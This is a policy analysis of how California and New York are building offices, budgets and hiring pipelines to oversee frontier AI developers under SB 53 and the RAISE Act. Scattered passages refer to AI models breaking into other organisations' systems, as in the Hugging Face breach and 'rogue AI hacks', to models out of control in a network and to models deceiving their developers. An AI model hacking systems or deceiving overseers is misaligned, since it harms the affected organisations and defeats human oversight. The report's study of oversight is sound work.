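Under SB 53, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. Together, these definitions determine which models and companies the law covers. The department has to favor definitions that companies can apply before they train a model and that outsiders can verify.

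Advising on changes to the law takes both legal and technical judgment. A threshold based on computing operations is fairly simple and lets companies plan ahead. But smaller models can be dangerous too, like the "non frontier" model involved in Anthropic's break-ins. The department could instead recommend a threshold based on abilities, which might cover such a model, but companies would then have to test a model before they knew whether it was covered.

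The department's list doesn't include "critical safety incident", the definition that caused the most trouble in 2026. Others pushed to change it, including OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it became law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Senator Wiener thinks the state made a mistake by choosing SB 53 over his earlier bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

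Governor Newsom has also signed two bills to strengthen safeguards for AI systems and an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It is unconfirmed whether either bill changes SB 53's definition of an incident.

The Department of Technology advertised for an Emerging Technology Program Manager, with applications due by 21 May 2026. According to a summary of the posting that Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* generated with AI, the manager is responsible for implementing AI safety legislation, frontier AI research and risk management, and the responsible adoption of new technology across state government. The manager would therefore have to divide their time between frontier models and other technology that state agencies want to adopt.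 Candidates had to qualify as an "Information Technology Manager II", a civil service grade for people who manage government technology, so the person hired may not have trained or tested a frontier model.

Whether the department filled the job is unconfirmed. Even someone who started in July would have only six months before the first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. One capable manager could probably do the work by consulting researchers and companies, since it is a yearly report on three definitions. The department's record is less encouraging, because it accepted every "no" in its first inventory of high-risk algorithms. It would again depend on what others chose to disclose, since SB 53 doesn't let it demand a developer's computing figures.

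## How is New York building its AI oversight office?

New York created one office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), to do the work that California divides between Cal OES and the Department of Technology. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. It has wider powers than Cal OES, and developers will pay its costs, but by early December 2026 only one of its full-time employees was publicly known.

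### Why a financial regulator?

The first version of the RAISE Act relied on existing agencies. It would have required developers to show unredacted safety documents to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the state's nearest equivalent to Cal OES, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Hochul's amendments dropped that access and created an office that reports to the superintendent of financial services. The change also brought oversight closer to the governor, who appoints the superintendent but not the attorney general, an elected official.

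The state has said little about why it chose DFS. In Hochul's announcement of the first signing, published as EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, acting superintendent Kaitlin Asrow called the department a leader in writing rules for financial companies' use of AI. That experience is useful, but the RAISE Act covers companies that train AI.

DFS was a practical choice for other reasons. Since 2017 it has required the financial companies it regulates to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same limit the RAISE Act sets for AI incidents. It also charges those companies for the cost of supervising them. A stand-alone agency would first have had to hire its own lawyers, accountants and IT staff.

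DIGIT may also work on issues other than frontier models. When Hochul proposed it on 13 January 2026, she described a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). It would coordinate work on online safety, social media, chatbots, pricing algorithms and AI-generated performers in advertisements. The RAISE Act does not name DIGIT and only requires an office in DFS to carry out the act. In May, Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) still described that office as "as-yet-unnamed".

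A broad office could have the same problem as California's cybersecurity center, where urgent work competes for staff time with reading confidential summaries. A complaint about a chatbot that harmed a child will get more attention from the press and the governor than a developer's quarterly filing. New York has at least put one official, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, in charge of frontier AI work.

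### What DIGIT can do that Cal OES can't

The most important difference is that DIGIT can make rules. Neither state's law specifies what an internal-use risk summary has to contain, so a developer can send a page of generalities, and Cal OES can only ask for more. DIGIT could write a rule requiring each summary to list the models that employees use, the tests the company ran on them and the results. Readers could then compare summaries across quarters and developers.

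DIGIT might also be able to make developers report cases like the Hugging Face breach. New York's definition of a critical safety incident has the same four categories as California's, so the breach would be just as hard to classify there. But the act, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule could require developers to report any case in which their models break into another organization's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. A developer might object that the legislature chose four kinds of incident and the office can't add a fifth, and the state could reply that the act's list of possible new requirements is expressly open-ended. If DIGIT tried this, I expect a court would have to settle the question.

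DIGIT's extra requirements can only concern information, so the office couldn't order a developer to add a safeguard or delay a release. Davis Polk notes that rules must also go through public notice and comment, which usually takes months. The rules also need an author who understands model evaluation well enough to name the useful test results, because a demand for "all relevant test results" would bring in either too much material or too little.

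It is unconfirmed whether DIGIT has proposed any rules. DFS has issued guidance that, according to National Law Review, makes internal-use summaries due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. If the first quarter covered is January to March 2027, DIGIT should receive its first summaries by 30 April.

New York's law also avoids two problems in California's. DIGIT may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. In California, it is unclear whether Cal OES may share the summaries at all. New York also requires a developer that follows an approved federal reporting standard instead of the state's to send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal authorities. In California, Cal OES might not receive such reports. Davis Polk notes that no such federal standard exists yet,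 so this second difference currently has no practical effect.

Registration is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a license. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. DIGIT must publish the list of companies that have filed, so a journalist could notice which companies are missing. The office also gets three named contacts at each company, which would save time in an emergency.

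DIGIT's $1,000 daily penalty for not registering is small, since a full year without a statement would cost a developer only $365,000 on top of its unpaid share. The attorney general might be able to sue for more, arguing that the company failed to send a required document. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would deal with companies that don't register, according to The Paypers.

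DIGIT's yearly report can also cover more than California's. Besides anonymized incident information, it may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and recommend changes to any part of the act. DIGIT could therefore tell legislators in general terms what it learned from the internal-use summaries, or recommend broadening the definition of an incident. California's Department of Technology isn't required to review that definition.

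DFS's strongest tool is its power to send examiners into a bank to inspect the books. But the RAISE Act is part of the state's general business law and doesn't expressly let DIGIT, or anyone else at DFS, inspect an AI developer. An official who doubts a summary can write to the company, propose a rule or refer the matter to the attorney general.

### Who pays for it

Developers eventually pay for New York's office through the act's proportional charges. In California, the same kind of work competes with schools and prisons for General Fund money.

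The size of DIGIT's budget is less certain. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that New York's budget includes $10.4 million to build computer systems and hire a team for the RAISE Act. Another reported figure is $9 million. Neither figure has been confirmed against the enacted state budget, and they may not cover the same things. Even $9 million would be more than ten times what California's governor requested for Cal OES's SB 53 work, but New York's money also has to pay for a register and a rulemaking office, and some of the computer spending may be one-time.

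If the cost is about $10 million a year and a dozen developers share it equally, each would pay over $800,000, nearly as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. Many developers could notice the yearly fee more than the penalty.

The shares probably won't be equal, but the act doesn't specify what they should be proportional to. If DFS uses total revenue, Google's advertising business would make it pay far more than Anthropic. If DFS uses the number of frontier models, a small company that releases often could pay more than a much larger one. Companies will probably lobby over the choice.

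Charging developers should make it easier to hire specialists, since the state can add a biologist without raising taxes or cutting another program. DFS would presumably still need authority in the state budget to spend the money. The charge also doesn't help until the law takes effect, so the state has had to cover the cost of preparing in 2026. The charge is for "administering" the act's obligations, and it isn't clear whether that includes the attorney general's lawsuits.

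### A year to prepare, and one known hire

New York had much longer to prepare than California did. These are the main dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the first version of the RAISE Act |
| 6 January 2026 | Legislators introduce the agreed amendment |
| 13 January 2026 | Hochul proposes DIGIT in her State of the State address |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the final version |
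| 21 September 2026 | Hochul announces DIGIT's first full-time hire |
| November 2026 | The state opens its registration portal |
| 17 November 2026 | The attorney general announces an AI enforcement unit |
| 1 January 2027 | The act takes effect, and large developers must have registered |
| 1 January 2028 | DIGIT's yearly reports begin |

The office's first full-time hire, a deputy director, came nine months after the law was first signed and almost six months after the final version. The date DFS advertised the job is unconfirmed, so the length of the search is unknown. The new deputy director had just over three months before the law took effect.

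WRFA reports that in the meantime Hochul brought together DFS, the state's Office of Information Technology Services and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services to prepare for the law. The agencies opened the portal in time for companies to register before the deadline. An experienced regulator can build a portal and a registration form without AI specialists, so this success is weak evidence of how well DIGIT will judge the documents it receives.

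Marc Gilman, the new deputy director, is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. He was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and was also its legal counsel, according to Infobae.

That background suits part of the job. Someone who has run a compliance department knows how companies write policies they can easily satisfy, and what records a company should have if it followed its policies. He can also write rules and guidance that a company's lawyers will find hard to misread. But nothing in the published accounts of his career suggests that he has tested a frontier model or assessed a biological weapons risk. He makes sense as a first hire, but if the next few are also compliance lawyers, DIGIT will have trouble with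 the questions that matter most, such as whether a company's tests would have caught a dangerous capability.

DIGIT's current headcount is unconfirmed. In September the state promised that more full-time staff would join "in the coming weeks and months", but no later count has been found. Finance.ua reported that the state hadn't specified the office's final size. The confirmed total is one full-time hire, plus an unknown number of existing DFS employees who may have other duties. A small office could read a dozen companies' summaries, but DIGIT needs capable technical readers by the end of April, when the first summaries are likely to be due.

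DIGIT can start some of the reading before developers file anything. Developers already publish frameworks under SB 53, and Davis Polk advises them to reuse their California compliance work for New York. An analyst at DFS could download those frameworks today and list the promises that are too vague to enforce.

### The Binghamton center

A public university may supply some of the missing technical skill. In January 2026 Hochul announced an independent AI research center at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) lists the funding as a $30 million gift from donors and $25 million from the state. Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and cofounder of the financial data company Bloomberg, led the donor group.

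The governor launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research in November, alongside the registration portal. The center will evaluate the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. This division of labor is sensible because university researchers can spend weeks checking whether a test for hacking ability is any good, and DIGIT can then decide whether to question the company or refer the matter to the attorney general.

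The $55 million is a total rather than a yearly sum, so comparing it directly with DIGIT's budget overstates the center's funding. Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, describes the state's $25 million as a capital investment, which normally means buildings and equipment. That leaves the $30 million gift to cover most other costs. Spread over ten years, the gift comes to $3 million a year, and the center also has its own research to do. The number of people who will review frameworks is unconfirmed, as is whether any have started.

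The RAISE Act doesn't mention the Binghamton center, so DIGIT has no duty to consult it. New York City's consumer protection agency had a similar arrangement with the city's technology office and often didn't use it. DIGIT could reduce this risk by committing in writing to send the center every new framework and to record what DIGIT did with the reply.

It is also unclear which documents the center may see. Anyone can read a published framework, but access to the internal-use summaries is less certain. DIGIT may share them with "other governmental entities", and a public university arguably is one. But the office must also take reasonable precautions to restrict the summaries to people authorized to know their contents, and a university lab has visiting researchers and graduate students who may soon apply for jobs at the companies concerned. Giving secure access to a small group of named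 reviewers would probably work. If the center can read only public documents, it will be limited to work that outside researchers could do anyway.

The center's independence also deserves some scrutiny. Secunda chairs Empire AI, the state-backed consortium that promotes AI research, and Pipe Dream reports that the center is part of that project. The RAISE Act exempts Empire AI from its requirements. I doubt the tie to Empire AI would bias the center's view of OpenAI or Google. Donors' investments in those companies, or research grants from them, would be a more serious conflict, and the center could address this by disclosing both.

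### The attorney general's AI unit

Attorney General Letitia James will bring the lawsuits under the RAISE Act. On 17 November she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the act. The unit belongs to the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will also develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office.

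Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the ASSET unit as apparently the first state enforcement team that works only on AI. In late November, about five weeks before the law took effect, Attorney General James was still looking for attorneys to staff it. Whether she is also hiring technologists is unconfirmed. If she isn't, the technical help the unit is supposed to give everyone else will have to come from the existing bureau or from consultants.

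The late start probably won't do much harm, because the first internal-use summaries aren't likely to arrive until spring and an investigation would come after that. A serious incident in January would be harder for the office to handle.

Frontier models are only part of the unit's work. Legal 500 lists other laws it will enforce, including ones on companion chatbots, AI-generated performers, intimate images and data security. Cases about chatbots and intimate images have identifiable victims who file complaints, while violations of a safety framework usually have no identifiable victims and prompt no complaints. Lawyers who take cases as they come in could therefore easily spend little time on the RAISE Act.

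In September, James's office issued an alert asking workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. The alert partly makes up for the lack of a whistleblower section in the RAISE Act, but employees who come forward have to rely on other laws for protection against retaliation.

Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reports that the same alert identified older laws James's office could use, including the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. A New York case over a model that broke into another company's computers might therefore closely resemble California's suit against OpenAI, with the frontier AI law playing a secondary role. Mondaq also reports that James's office helped draft the RAISE Act, so some of her staff should already know it well.

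### How the two designs compare

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated or added duty | Added to the work of Cal OES's cybersecurity center | New office in DFS, which may also handle other technology laws |
| Source of money | General Fund | Charges on large frontier developers |
| Rulemaking power | Only to recognize equivalent federal reporting standards | The whole act, including new reporting requirements |
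| Time from signing to first duties | About three months | Just over a year, or nine months from the final version |

New York's design looks better than California's on all four points, but so far only the extra time has had a visible effect. Cal OES had to accept filings six months before its new funding was due, and it was still writing procedures in August. New York had a portal, a named official and an enforcement unit before the first duty applied. It could also observe California's first year, including the dispute over whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable.

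The other three advantages depend on what DIGIT does with them. It still has to write good rules and find people to hire with the money from developers. California's design is less impressive on paper, but the state has already sued a frontier developer under its older laws. A fair comparison won't be possible until both states have handled a full year of filings.

### Does AI safety belong in a financial regulator?

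Placing DIGIT within DFS hasn't caused much public argument. Tech:NYC (2026), a technology industry group, welcomed DIGIT in January as "forward-thinking" and said businesses needed a clear, consistent framework. It was supporting the office as a whole, so its support isn't evidence that DFS is the right place to judge catastrophic risk.

It is reasonable to doubt that DFS is the right agency for this work. Its experts know banking, insurance and cybersecurity, and few people join a financial regulator to study biological weapons or AI models that deceive their developers. But no New York agency already had a team of model evaluators, so the state would have had to hire them or borrow them from a university like Binghamton wherever it put the office.

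Emergencies are a better argument against DFS. Cal OES has contacts at the FBI and a warning center that operates around the clock, while a financial regulator mostly deals with problems that can wait until morning. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring warnings of imminent death or serious injury to go to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The homeland security division is also involved in the preparations. But a Friday night report about a model out of control in a company's network might not meet the law's standard for such a warning, and someone at DIGIT would still need to read it before Monday. The two agencies could agree on who reads such reports and test the arrangement with a fake one.

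I think there is also a real risk that a financial regulator will turn safety into paperwork, especially with a compliance lawyer as the first hire. A bank can have a complete set of policies and still fail, and an AI developer can complete a checklist with tests that wouldn't detect a dangerous model. But under the RAISE Act, officials are meant to check whether companies follow policies they wrote themselves, and financial supervisors have more practice at that than almost anyone in state government. For example, large banks use their own mathematical models to estimate how much they could lose, and supervisors employ specialists to check how good those models are.

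Bank supervisors can do this because they have the specialists and can demand to see the bank's data. DIGIT may be able to hire specialists with the developers' money, but it would need the legislature to give it a power to inspect before it could demand data. The first yearly report in which it can recommend such a power comes in January 2028.

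## Why are these jobs hard to fill, and what has been tried?

New York can charge developers for the cost of specialists, and California's governor requested ten positions for SB 53, but by early December 2026, DIGIT's deputy director was the only confirmed full-time hire for either law. An agency can be short of specialists because lawmakers authorized too few jobs, because too few qualified people apply, or because the hiring process loses qualified applicants. These problems need different remedies, since adding positions won't help if the application form screens out good candidates.

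### How to tell the shortages apart

If an agency has too few authorized positions, it fills them promptly but its staff still can't keep up. If qualified people are scarce, the agency interviews every plausible applicant, hires none and has to advertise again. If the hiring process is at fault, good candidates apply, but the state screens them out on a technicality or makes its offer after they have taken another job.

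Separating these explanations requires records for each kind of job, including how many qualified people applied, who turned down an offer and how long each step took. Minnesota collects some of this. Minnesota Management and Budget's *State Agency Open Positions Report* (2026) follows from a 2025 law that requires the state to list openings unfilled for at least six months, by agency and job title, and to identify the titles that take longest to fill. California publishes vacancy rates for whole departments, which don't show whether the empty jobs at Cal OES are for AI analysts or radio engineers. New York has less, though *New York Assembly Bill A02633* (2025) would order a study of vacancies and understaffing across state agencies.

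The relevant supply is the number of capable people who would accept a particular job in Sacramento or Albany at the pay on offer. A survey of people who want to work in AI policy wouldn't measure this, because it would include many who can't judge a test of a model's weapons knowledge and miss model evaluators who have never considered a state job.

### Three jobs advertised in spring 2026

In March 2026, an anonymous recruiting notice circulated online among people interested in AI safety. It urged them to apply for three state jobs and to contact the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had cosponsored SB 53. The notice's pay ranges and deadlines are more useful than its claims about the jobs' importance, which deserve some skepticism because they come from advocates with a stake in who gets hired.

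Two of the jobs, a technical advisor and a technology attorney, were in the California attorney general's office. The advisor job required at least three years of technical experience after college and paid $114,000 to $153,000 a year. The attorney job required a California law license and paid $144,000 to $193,000. In New York, the job of DIGIT's deputy director paid $172,787 to $213,995. Applications for the advisor and deputy director jobs closed on 7 April, so readers of the notice had at most about five weeks to apply. The attorney posting stayed open until 11 May.

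Applicants for the advisor job had to enter their years of experience in various subjects, and the notice warned that the form could reject them automatically. The notice advised them to include the years they had spent on a doctorate and to be generous in their estimates. Otherwise, a new PhD who had spent five years studying how AI models deceive their trainers might enter "zero" and be rejected before anyone read the application.

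This is evidence that the process can lose qualified people, but it doesn't show how many it has lost. The advice also favors people who read the notice over equally good applicants who fill in the form cautiously, and some readers may take "generous" as permission to exaggerate.

The advisor job shows that Attorney General Bonta's office tried to recruit a technologist, as he promised in 2025. Neither California job has been confirmed as filled.

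### What the jobs pay

In August, DFS advertised for two managers to work under DIGIT's deputy director. One would manage the office's AI experts and policy staff, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026). The other would handle budgets, computer systems and contractors, according to DFS's *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026).

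California is also recruiting through the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), the nonprofit that places scientists in state government. CCST's *AI Science Advisor to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services* (2026) and *AI Science Advisor to the California Department of Technology* (2026) advertise jobs for senior experts. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Fellow, California Department of Technology*, an AI-written summary of the posting, describes a more junior job.

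| Job | Who pays the salary | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Technical advisor | California attorney general | $114,000–153,000 |
| Technology attorney | California attorney general | $144,000–193,000 |
| AI Science Advisor, Cal OES or Department of Technology | CCST | $190,000–220,000 |
| AI Policy Fellow, Department of Technology | CCST | $90,000–110,000 |
| Deputy director for the RAISE Act | DFS | $172,787–213,995 |
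| Assistant directors for policy and operations | DFS | $127,507–160,911 |

Frontier AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than any of these jobs do, often with stock on top. The government bodies that compete most directly for the same people are CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, whose current pay ranges are unconfirmed. No state will match the companies' pay, but the states need only a handful of specialists, and some capable people will take a lower salary to do public work. Universities regularly recruit scientists on that basis.

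The differences between the public jobs are easier to fix. California's attorney general offered the lawyer up to $40,000 more than the technologist, even though the office lacks technical staff. CCST's lowest salary for a science advisor is $37,000 more than the most the attorney general's advisor could earn. The comparison isn't exact, because CCST asks for ten years of experience instead of three. Still, the higher salary gives anyone qualified for both jobs a clear reason to choose the one at CCST, which isn't on the state payroll.

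New York has less room to raise the deputy director's pay. The range matches the one in DFS's *Executive Deputy Superintendent for Research & Innovation*, a job at the top of the department. Pay for the AI experts lower down could be a bigger problem. Their pay ranges are unconfirmed, but DFS's *Financial Services Specialist 2 (Cybersecurity), SG-23* (2026) offered $86,681 to $109,650. If DIGIT hired model evaluators at that grade, their maximum salary would be below the minimum for California's technical advisor.

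State jobs also offer pensions, good health insurance and job security. DFS's postings mention a federal program that cancels the remaining student debt of public employees after 120 monthly payments, which could be worth a lot to a young lawyer. But the California Department of Justice warned applicants in a reposted advertisement that state employees faced temporary pay cuts from July 2025 in exchange for extra leave. Since 1 July 2026 California has also required its workers to be in the office four days a week, according to Abridged's *California recruits thousands of state workers a year* (2026). Some AI researchers who usually work remotely will find that harder to accept than the salary.

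### How the hiring process works

California groups state jobs into classifications, each with its own minimum qualifications and pay. According to its careers page, Cal OES can consider applicants for a vacancy only after they pass an examination for the right classification. The examination could be a written test, a structured interview or an online self-assessment. Even if it is only a self-assessment, someone from an AI company has to learn that it exists and work out which classification covers the job. People who already work for the state may be able to transfer without taking an examination.

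After that, managers have usually scored the written applications. In Governing's *California tests faster more flexible rules for filling state jobs*, Nick Maduros, who now oversees state hiring, said managers spent days scoring hundreds of applications with a rigid rubric that didn't necessarily produce better hires. He said that when he ran the state's tax and fee department, the process took so long that the department lost qualified candidates to other jobs. He was promoting a reform, but he had run the department he was describing, and his account is the most direct evidence that the process itself causes a shortage.

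A rubric stops a manager from hiring a friend and gives an unsuccessful applicant something to challenge. But it works badly for a new specialty because its writer has to know in advance which experience counts. Years of "information technology experience" are weak evidence that someone can tell whether a company tested a model with its safeguards on.

Pay rules are another obstacle. California normally starts new employees at the bottom of a job's pay range, and an agency needs a specific justification, such as extraordinary qualifications, to offer more. A realistic first offer for the technical advisor job may therefore have been closer to $114,000 than to $153,000.

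New York's hiring rules depend on a job's civil service class. For a job in the competitive class, such as the one in DFS's *Information Technology Specialist 3 Programming, SG-23* (2026), candidates normally take an exam and the agency chooses from the top scorers. In the non-competitive class, which includes the cybersecurity job, candidates must meet minimum qualifications but don't take a competitive exam. DIGIT's assistant directors are in the exempt class. Applicants send a résumé and a letter, and DFS can dismiss the people it hires at will.

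DIGIT also defines experience flexibly. Its assistant directors need ten years of relevant work, but a doctorate can replace seven years and a law degree can replace six. The policy director needs three years in jobs involving AI, and the operations director needs three in technology. Neither job requires experience testing a frontier model, which is reasonable for managers if the AI experts who report to them have it.

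Other rules also limit who can be hired. The jobs in both DFS postings are in Albany or New York City, with some telecommuting, though applicants don't have to live in New York already. DFS won't sponsor employment visas, which excludes many foreign researchers in a field that has a lot of them. Both appointments also need approval from the governor's appointments office and the state's Division of the Budget.

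Ethics rules can especially discourage applicants who have worked at AI companies. Under California's Political Reform Act, officials have to disclose certain investments and stay out of decisions that could materially affect their finances. An engineer who still holds stock in OpenAI would be of little use in a case against OpenAI. The rule is necessary, but anyone who can't sell their stock quickly may wait a few years before applying.

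### Vacancy rates and time to hire

California has many empty jobs. The California Department of Finance's *Position Vacancy Report* (2026) gives these averages for the year to June 2025:

| Agency | Authorized positions | Average vacancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 1,912 | 23.1% |
| Department of Justice | 6,078 | 17.3% |
| Department of Technology | 1,105 | 14.5% |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | 52 | 29.5% |
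| State Personnel Board | 75 | 24.8% |

At those rates, Cal OES had about 440 empty positions while the legislature was considering SB 53, and one or two of the Justice Department's eight proposed positions would be empty at any given time. The Privacy Protection Agency may be the best comparison for a small AI office, because it also regulates technology companies and needs people who understand their products. Its vacancy rate was still 26.4 percent at the end of the year, down from 37.5 percent at the start. The vacancy rate at the State Personnel Board, which oversees merit-based hiring, rose to a third by June 2025.

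CalHR, the state's personnel department, told Abridged that the statewide rate had since fallen to 15.7 percent by August 2026, from 17.1 percent in 2025.

A vacancy rate doesn't show why jobs are empty. Cal OES might have had 440 openings that nobody wanted, or it might have left some of them empty to save money. In principle, the agency could have converted two of them into jobs reading SB 53 filings without waiting for the governor's request. But agencies often spend the money for vacant jobs on other things, so a vacant position may have no money left for a salary.

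A California agency that takes a year to find an AI specialist could also lose the position before it finds anyone, because in 2024 the state adopted a budget provision for eliminating vacant positions. Officials expected the provision to save about $1.5 billion. In a December 2025 letter, the Joint Legislative Budget Committee (2025) said its review of the proposed cuts had considered their effect on newly enacted laws.

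California gets plenty of applicants for state jobs overall. CalHR's *California Fast-Tracks Hiring* (2025) counted more than 1.4 million applications by mid-November 2025. The state hires about 20,000 people a year by one official count and 28,500 by another, though the higher count may include moves between state jobs. That is at least 49 applications for each hire. Few of those applicants could evaluate a frontier model, and the volume makes it harder for a manager to find the ones who can, especially if everyone is scored on the same rubric.

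GovOps' *W4CA Lessons Learned* (2023) reports that hiring took an average of 83 days in a 2023 recruitment campaign. Participating departments had to promise to prioritize hiring, so the usual wait was probably longer. CalHR's director, Monica Erickson, said in 2026 that most recruitments should take about 90 days. They take longer when managers wait until applications arrive to choose screening criteria or assemble an interview panel, or when other urgent work interrupts them. An agency could avoid much of that delay by preparing before it advertises.

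The vacancy rate and average time to hire at New York's DFS are unconfirmed. The state isn't struggling to hire in general. Its workforce, excluding the public universities, grew 2.7 percent in 2025 to 155,448, the third yearly increase in a row, according to *DiNapoli* in the Yonkers Times.

Hochul announced the hiring of DIGIT's deputy director on 21 September, 167 days after applications closed on 7 April. If the job was in the exempt class, like the assistant directors' jobs, examinations did not cause the delay. The state may have had trouble finding a good candidate, the approvals may have been slow, or the person it chose may have needed time to leave his previous job.

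Applications for the two assistant director jobs closed on 17 September. If those searches take as long, both assistant directors will be in place in early March 2027, two months after the law takes effect and about four weeks before the first quarter ends. Under DFS guidance, developers have 30 days after the quarter ends to file their internal-use summaries for it. This schedule would be tight but workable if DIGIT had already recruited the AI experts the assistant directors are supposed to manage, but it would leave little time if DFS planned to wait for the assistant directors before choosing their staff.

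### Faster screening and jobs without exams

California's main reform is a hiring guide announced in July 2026. Managers can screen applications against a few job-related criteria instead of scoring every answer, and they check minimum qualifications only for people they want to interview. Screening had taken an average of 23.6 staff hours per recruitment. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California accelerates and modernizes state hiring process* (2026) projects that the reform will cut screening time by 80 to 85 percent, and CalHR reported a cut of nearly 87 percent in its first pilot.

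Those figures measure staff time. Saving 20 hours could shorten a 90-day recruitment by several weeks if applications had been waiting for review, or by almost nothing if the delay came from approvals and interview schedules. The guide could help AI recruits more by letting a manager who understands the subject read an unusual résumé before a formula rejects it than by saving time. But departments may still use other merit-based methods, and it is unconfirmed whether the agencies working on SB 53 have adopted the guide.

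New York State has gone further by waiving exams for many jobs through a program called NY HELPS. State agencies had hired 42,506 people through it by the end of May 2026, according to New York Focus (2026). New York City hasn't joined, and exams there can add months or even years to hiring, according to *New York City Had a Chance to Ease Its Staffing Crisis* (Garber, 2026). The city tried to join in 2024 but gave up after labor unions sued.

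The large number of hires shows that agencies find the waiver useful, but not how good the new employees are. New York is also changing the exams. Under a new system that officials described to the New York State Assembly, most candidates will complete an online questionnaire about their training and experience. This should be much faster than a traditional test, but it could repeat California's problem if candidates earn points for the wrong kinds of experience.

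DFS listed its July programming job and DIGIT's assistant director jobs as outside NY HELPS, though the assistant director jobs are in the exempt class and don't need the program's waiver. The exempt class suits a new office because DFS can set its own requirements and adjust the salary to the candidate's experience. But the department can dismiss exempt employees at will, which makes them easier to pressure. An analyst who concludes that a politically important company misled the state should be able to write that down without worrying about their job. The governor's office also approves the appointments, and governors have their own relationships with AI companies. New York could reduce the risk by using exempt jobs for managers and giving the technical readers more job protection.

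### Placing experts through a nonprofit

The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) has avoided most of California's hiring rules by employing the experts itself. Under an agreement with each agency, its advisors work full-time in the agency and attend senior staff meetings. CCST describes the Cal OES job as advising on AI safety law, including catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. CCST has placed 10 to 15 scientists and engineers a year in state government since 2009, according to its *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)*.

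The main advantage of hiring through CCST is speed. CCST advertised in April and wanted the advisors to start in May, a pace few state recruitments could match. It can also pay an exceptional candidate more than the advertised salary. By early December, however, no appointment to any of these jobs had been confirmed, so it isn't known whether the faster process found anyone.

Judging by the qualifications CCST wanted, the Cal OES job may not have been easy to fill. CCST's preferred candidate has a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least ten years in technology or cybersecurity, and several years of work across frontier AI, safety incidents, standards and monitoring. The candidate has also trained and deployed frontier models, knows California politics, and has the trust of companies and universities. These are preferences, and CCST would surely accept less. But very few people have both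 trained a frontier model and worked on California policy, and most of them could earn much more elsewhere. A shortage of qualified applicants seems the most likely obstacle for this job, and the state could ease it by splitting the job between a technical expert and someone who knows California politics.

The jobs are also temporary. CCST's *AI Science Advisor* (2026) describes a job at the Department of Technology that runs from May 2026 to June 2027, with any extension dependent on funding. That term covers the department's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions, due on 1 January 2027, but not the second set. If the advisor leaves in June 2027 without training a permanent employee, the department will have to start again.

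The junior fellowship in the same department has the same dates. The fellow would contribute to reports for the legislature and advise on frontier AI safety. The fellowship pays $90,000 to $110,000, less than the attorney general's technical advisor job, but it is a smaller commitment for a mid-career researcher who wants to try government for a year. If some fellows later take permanent state jobs, California will gain more from the program than their year of advice. CCST could help the state judge this by publishing how many do.

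Other states are copying the model. Arizona State University's *Michigan Science, Technology, and Public Policy Fellowship Seeks AI Expert* (2026) describes a new program that puts scientists with doctorates into Michigan's government. Its AI fellow will spend a year at the state's environment department, with a second year if there is money. Michigan has no frontier AI law, so the program doesn't test whether the model works for enforcing one.

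### Borrowing from universities and recruiting through referrals

CCST's advisors may be able to stay connected to their current employer through an interjurisdictional exchange, a kind of staff loan. This could attract a professor who wouldn't give up tenure for a one-year job. But the professor's main career would still be elsewhere, and their university may receive research money from the companies that file reports with Cal OES. The state would need to know about that money before the loan began.

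University students are cheaper than specialists but can't replace them. CITRIS, a University of California research center, places students in the Department of Technology with money from the governor's budget, according to its *Shaping California's Digital Future*. The most recent group worked about ten hours a week for $25 an hour from January to May 2026, according to CITRIS's *Apply now*. A capable graduate student could compare published frameworks in that time but shouldn't be expected to judge a confidential risk assessment. Some students may return as full-time employees.

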